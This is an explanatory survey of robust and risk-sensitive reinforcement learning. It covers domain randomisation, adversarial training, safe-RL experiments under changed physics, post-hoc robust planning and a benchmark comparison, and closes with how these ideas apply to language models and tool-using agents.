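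*Domain randomisation* trains one policy on many versions of a simulator, drawing physical quantities such as mass and friction at random from a chosen range at the start of each training run. Researchers first used it to help robots trained in simulation work in the real world. In 2017 Josh Tobin and colleagues applied it to the appearance of objects, and in 2018 Xue Bin Peng and colleagues applied it to robot dynamics. Domain randomisation maximises the average result over the range rather than the worst case. If the fall rate on the last ledge varies evenly between 1% and 5%, the agent therefore takes the ledge, whereas a robust planner avoids it.

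*Adversarial training* replaces the random changes with an opponent that also learns. In a well-known 2017 version by Lerrel Pinto and colleagues, the opponent pushes the robot with forces of limited strength and is rewarded more the worse the robot does. The two train against each other, so the pushes concentrate on the robot's current weaknesses. This resembles the contest in a robust MDP, but a trained opponent may fail to find the worst case, so a policy that withstands it is not guaranteed to withstand a stronger one.

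### Exponential utility under changed physics

Using exponential utility is equivalent to planning against an opponent that is penalized for distorting the probabilities, so it might help when the physics changes. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (Noorani, Mavridis and Baras, 2022) tested this on Cart-Pole, where a cart must move left and right to keep a pole upright. Agents trained with a pole of length 0.5 were tested with lengths between 0.2 and 0.8, and the results were averaged over ten independent training runs.

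At the original length, the average returns of risk-averse and risk-neutral agents did not differ significantly. As the length changed, the risk-neutral agent's average return over its worst 10% of runs fell quickly, while the risk-averse agent's stayed stable over a wider range of lengths. This was true of both learning methods tested: REINFORCE, which updates the policy from complete runs, and an actor-critic method, which also learns a value function and updates at every step. The degree of risk aversion did not need fine tuning, and in the actor-critic tests almost any small amount was enough.

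But robustness may not be the whole explanation. Noorani and colleagues also trained risk-seeking agents, which give good outcomes more weight, and they too were slightly more robust than the risk-neutral ones. An opponent that makes outcomes worse can't explain that result. Some of the benefit may come from easier learning, since the risk-neutral actor-critic agent needed 5,000 training episodes to match the performance the others reached in 2,000.

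The results were less clear on Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a two-link pendulum. Agents trained with a first link of length 1.0 and were tested with lengths from 0.7 to 1.3. Risk aversion again gave the most stable results with REINFORCE, but with the actor-critic method it helped only when the change in length was small. Both tasks are simple, and each test changed only one length.

### Meeting a safety limit in changed environments

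Queeney and Benosman tested their method, which is averse only to model uncertainty, on five simulated control tasks with a safety limit. One task is to swing up a pole on a cart, and the other four are walking and running with a two-legged robot and a four-legged robot. Each trial has 1,000 steps, and the agent may break the safety rule on at most 100 of them on average. They trained each agent for a million steps, then changed the physics and checked whether it still met the limit.

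The method creates model uncertainty artificially by making five altered copies of each transition the agent has experienced. In each copy, every state variable changes by up to 20% more or less than it really did. The method then ranks the copies from worst to best and averages their values, giving worse copies more weight. With the settings used, the worst copy gets a weight of about 46%, and the others get 23%, 15%, 10% and 6%. A risk-neutral version gives each copy 20%.

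The experiments compared both versions with standard safe learning, domain randomisation and adversarial training. In adversarial training, an opponent replaced the agent's action with a harmful one 5% of the time. The table gives reward and safety cost relative to standard safe learning, averaged over all the test environments.

| Training method | Safety limit met | Reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
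| Standard safe learning | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Altered copies, equal weights | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| Altered copies, more weight on the worst | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Domain randomisation, right quantity varied | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomisation, wrong quantity varied | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Adversarial training | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

Most of the improvement came from training on altered transitions. Giving extra weight to the worst ones raised the share of cases that met the limit by only six more percentage points, but it also reduced the safety cost considerably.

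Domain randomisation depended on the designer anticipating the right change. It earned the highest reward when training and testing varied the same physical quantity, but that test favoured it because the training environments were a subset of the test environments. When training varied a different quantity, it was hardly safer than standard learning. Queeney and Benosman's method used no specific information about the test changes and still met the limit about as often as adversarial training. It also avoids using an opponent to disturb the robot during training, which would be dangerous on real hardware.

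The cautious agents earned more reward on average than the standard one in changed environments, but these results don't show how much reward they give up when the environment stays the same. The safety limit allows a policy to break the safety rule on up to a tenth of its steps, and even the safest method exceeded that limit in 18% of cases.

### Adding robustness after training

Robust training can make learning unstable, and before seeing how the agent performs, the designer must decide how cautious it should be. Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026), in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead take an agent that has finished ordinary training and make it more cautious while it acts. The agent must have learned a model of its environment, a policy and a value function.

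Before each action, their method does the following:

1. It simulates several possible courses of action on the learned model, starting from what the trained policy would do.
2. After each simulated step, it moves the predicted state a limited distance in the direction that lowers its value most.
3. It cuts a simulation short if several separately trained copies of the model disagree too much about what comes next.
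4. It uses the results to choose a better action than the trained policy's own.

Moving the predicted states serves as the opponent in a robust MDP, but the method measures harm with the ordinary value function, which assumes that nothing goes wrong later. Looking one step ahead is equivalent to one update of the robust Bellman equation. Looking further ahead loses the link to the true worst case, so the method has no formal guarantee.

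Herremans and colleagues tested their method on two simulated robots: Reacher, an arm that has to touch a target, and Hopper, which moves on one leg. They changed Reacher's damping and gearing, and Hopper's torso mass and friction. They chose the same Hopper quantities as Pinto and colleagues to avoid picking the changes that best suited their own method. Their agent's performance fell less than the original agent's in every case, including when they changed two quantities at once.

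Herremans and colleagues also removed parts of the method to find out which ones mattered. Planning ahead without moving the predicted states often did not help, though it helped considerably on Reacher. Without the check for disagreement between models, the method did worse on Reacher than the original agent, because the planner exploited errors in the learned model. Letting the predicted states move further made the Hopper more robust up to a point, and then performance declined. The researchers set this distance by hand, increasing it for as long as robustness improved, so their results show what the method can do with well-chosen settings.

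### A comparison of many methods

The results of these experiments are hard to compare because each uses its own tasks and changes. *Robust Gymnasium (2025)* addresses this with a shared collection of more than sixty tasks. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) focus on the algorithms, testing 17 robust and 6 standard methods under 273 kinds and degrees of change. On their scale, a random policy usually scores about 0 and an expert or other reference policy about 100.

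In the main comparison, robust methods scored 10.3 points higher than standard ones under the smallest changes and 5.1 points higher under the largest. For the walking robots, the smallest changes alter gravity, body shape or motor gearing by 10%, and the largest by 40%. Both groups' scores fell as the changes grew.

Part of this advantage comes from the standard learning algorithms that the robust methods build on, some of which are better than others. Chen and colleagues therefore also compared each robust method with the algorithm it extends, where they had a match. In the table, *online* methods keep interacting with a simulator during training, while *offline* methods learn from a fixed set of records.

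| Type of robust method | Gain over its own base algorithm | 95% interval | Methods compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, changes the learning rule | 5.5 | 2.8 to 8.3 | 3 |
| Online, changes the simulator | 6.6 | 3.8 to 9.6 | 2 |
| Offline, changes the learning rule | 3.8 | 0.8 to 6.4 | 1 |
| Offline, changes the data | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.1 | 1 |
| Offline, generates data with a learned model | 2.5 | −0.3 to 4.9 | 3 |

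The last type scored 9.8 points above the average standard method but only 2.5 above its own base algorithm, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. The online methods have a clearer benefit. Chen and colleagues suggest that fixed records may contain too few examples of the changes in the test. The method closest to a textbook robust MDP, which uses a worst-case Bellman update, is missing from this table because it had no matching base algorithm.

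Some methods did well against changes they had not trained for. On Hopper, a domain-randomised agent did best under changed dynamics, including a 20% reduction in motor gearing, although its training had varied the gearing by at most 10%. It also did best when its actions took effect late, which its training had not covered. An agent trained against false sensor readings did best under sensor errors and also when its actions were distorted. These results are more encouraging than Queeney and Benosman's result for randomising the wrong quantity, but they concern a single robot, and a strong base algorithm may again explain part of the difference.

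Combinations of changes were much harder to handle. Chen and colleagues tested their strongest online and offline methods under several realistic changes at once, such as different friction and mass, occasional pushes, noisy motors and delayed actions. Both methods lost more than half of their normal score. On Hopper, a delay of just one or two control steps reduced the score by about two thirds, because the robot has to balance and falls over if it reacts late.

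Methods that need a lot of computation for each decision may be too slow for real robots. A control step on Hopper lasts 8 milliseconds, but Herremans and colleagues' planner takes 90 to 150 milliseconds per decision, depending on the graphics card. A simulator can pause until the planner finishes, but a real robot with the same control rate would act 11 to 19 steps late unless the planner became much faster. That delay could do more harm than the extra caution prevents.

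An agent can also score highly while behaving unsafely. In one task, a simulated robot arm had to open a drawer without straining its joints, under conditions outside its training range. A domain-randomised agent opened the drawer in 99.6% of runs but exceeded the joint-strain limit in every one. An agent trained with SPiDR, which adds a penalty where simulated models disagree about what will happen, opened the drawer equally often and stayed within the limit in 84% of runs. The domain-randomised agent's training objective did not include joint strain, so the agent had no incentive to limit the strain.

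Changes in what the agent sees can reduce its performance more than changes in physics. Chen and colleagues tested a *vision-language-action model*, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, on inserting a battery into a computer mouse. The model kept 95% of its normal performance under the largest change in gravity, but only 33% with the most blurred images. A standard robust MDP would not address the blur, because it assumes that the agent knows the current state.

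### Language models and agents that use tools

For a language model that only writes text, the transitions are known. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or word fragment), and the next state is that text with the token added. An uncertainty set for these transitions would have only one member, so a robust planner would behave exactly like an ordinary one. The uncertain parts are which prompts people will write, how they will respond, and whether the reward measures what they want.

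Risk-sensitive objectives can still make a difference, because the quality of answers varies. Suppose 2% of one model's answers do serious harm and score −100 while the rest score 10, and another model always gives a harmless but vague answer worth 6. Training for CVaR at 5%, the average score of the worst 5% of answers, would favour the vague model (6 against −34), although most users would get a less useful answer.

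The result also depends on whether training applies CVaR to all prompts together or to each prompt separately. If every answer to the hardest 5% of prompts scores lower than any answer to the rest, CVaR at 5% over all prompts doesn't depend on how the model handles the other 95%. Applying it to each prompt separately avoids this, but requires sampling several answers per prompt. Neither version helps if the reward gives a harmful answer a high score.

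An agent that runs programs, visits websites or sends messages faces unknown transitions. A command can fail, a page may have changed since training, and another person may reply in an unexpected way. A robust MDP fits this situation in principle, but no designer could list every possible web page as a next state. Domain randomisation and adversarial training don't need such a list. A designer could make simulated tools fail at random during training, or train an opponent to choose which tools return misleading text.
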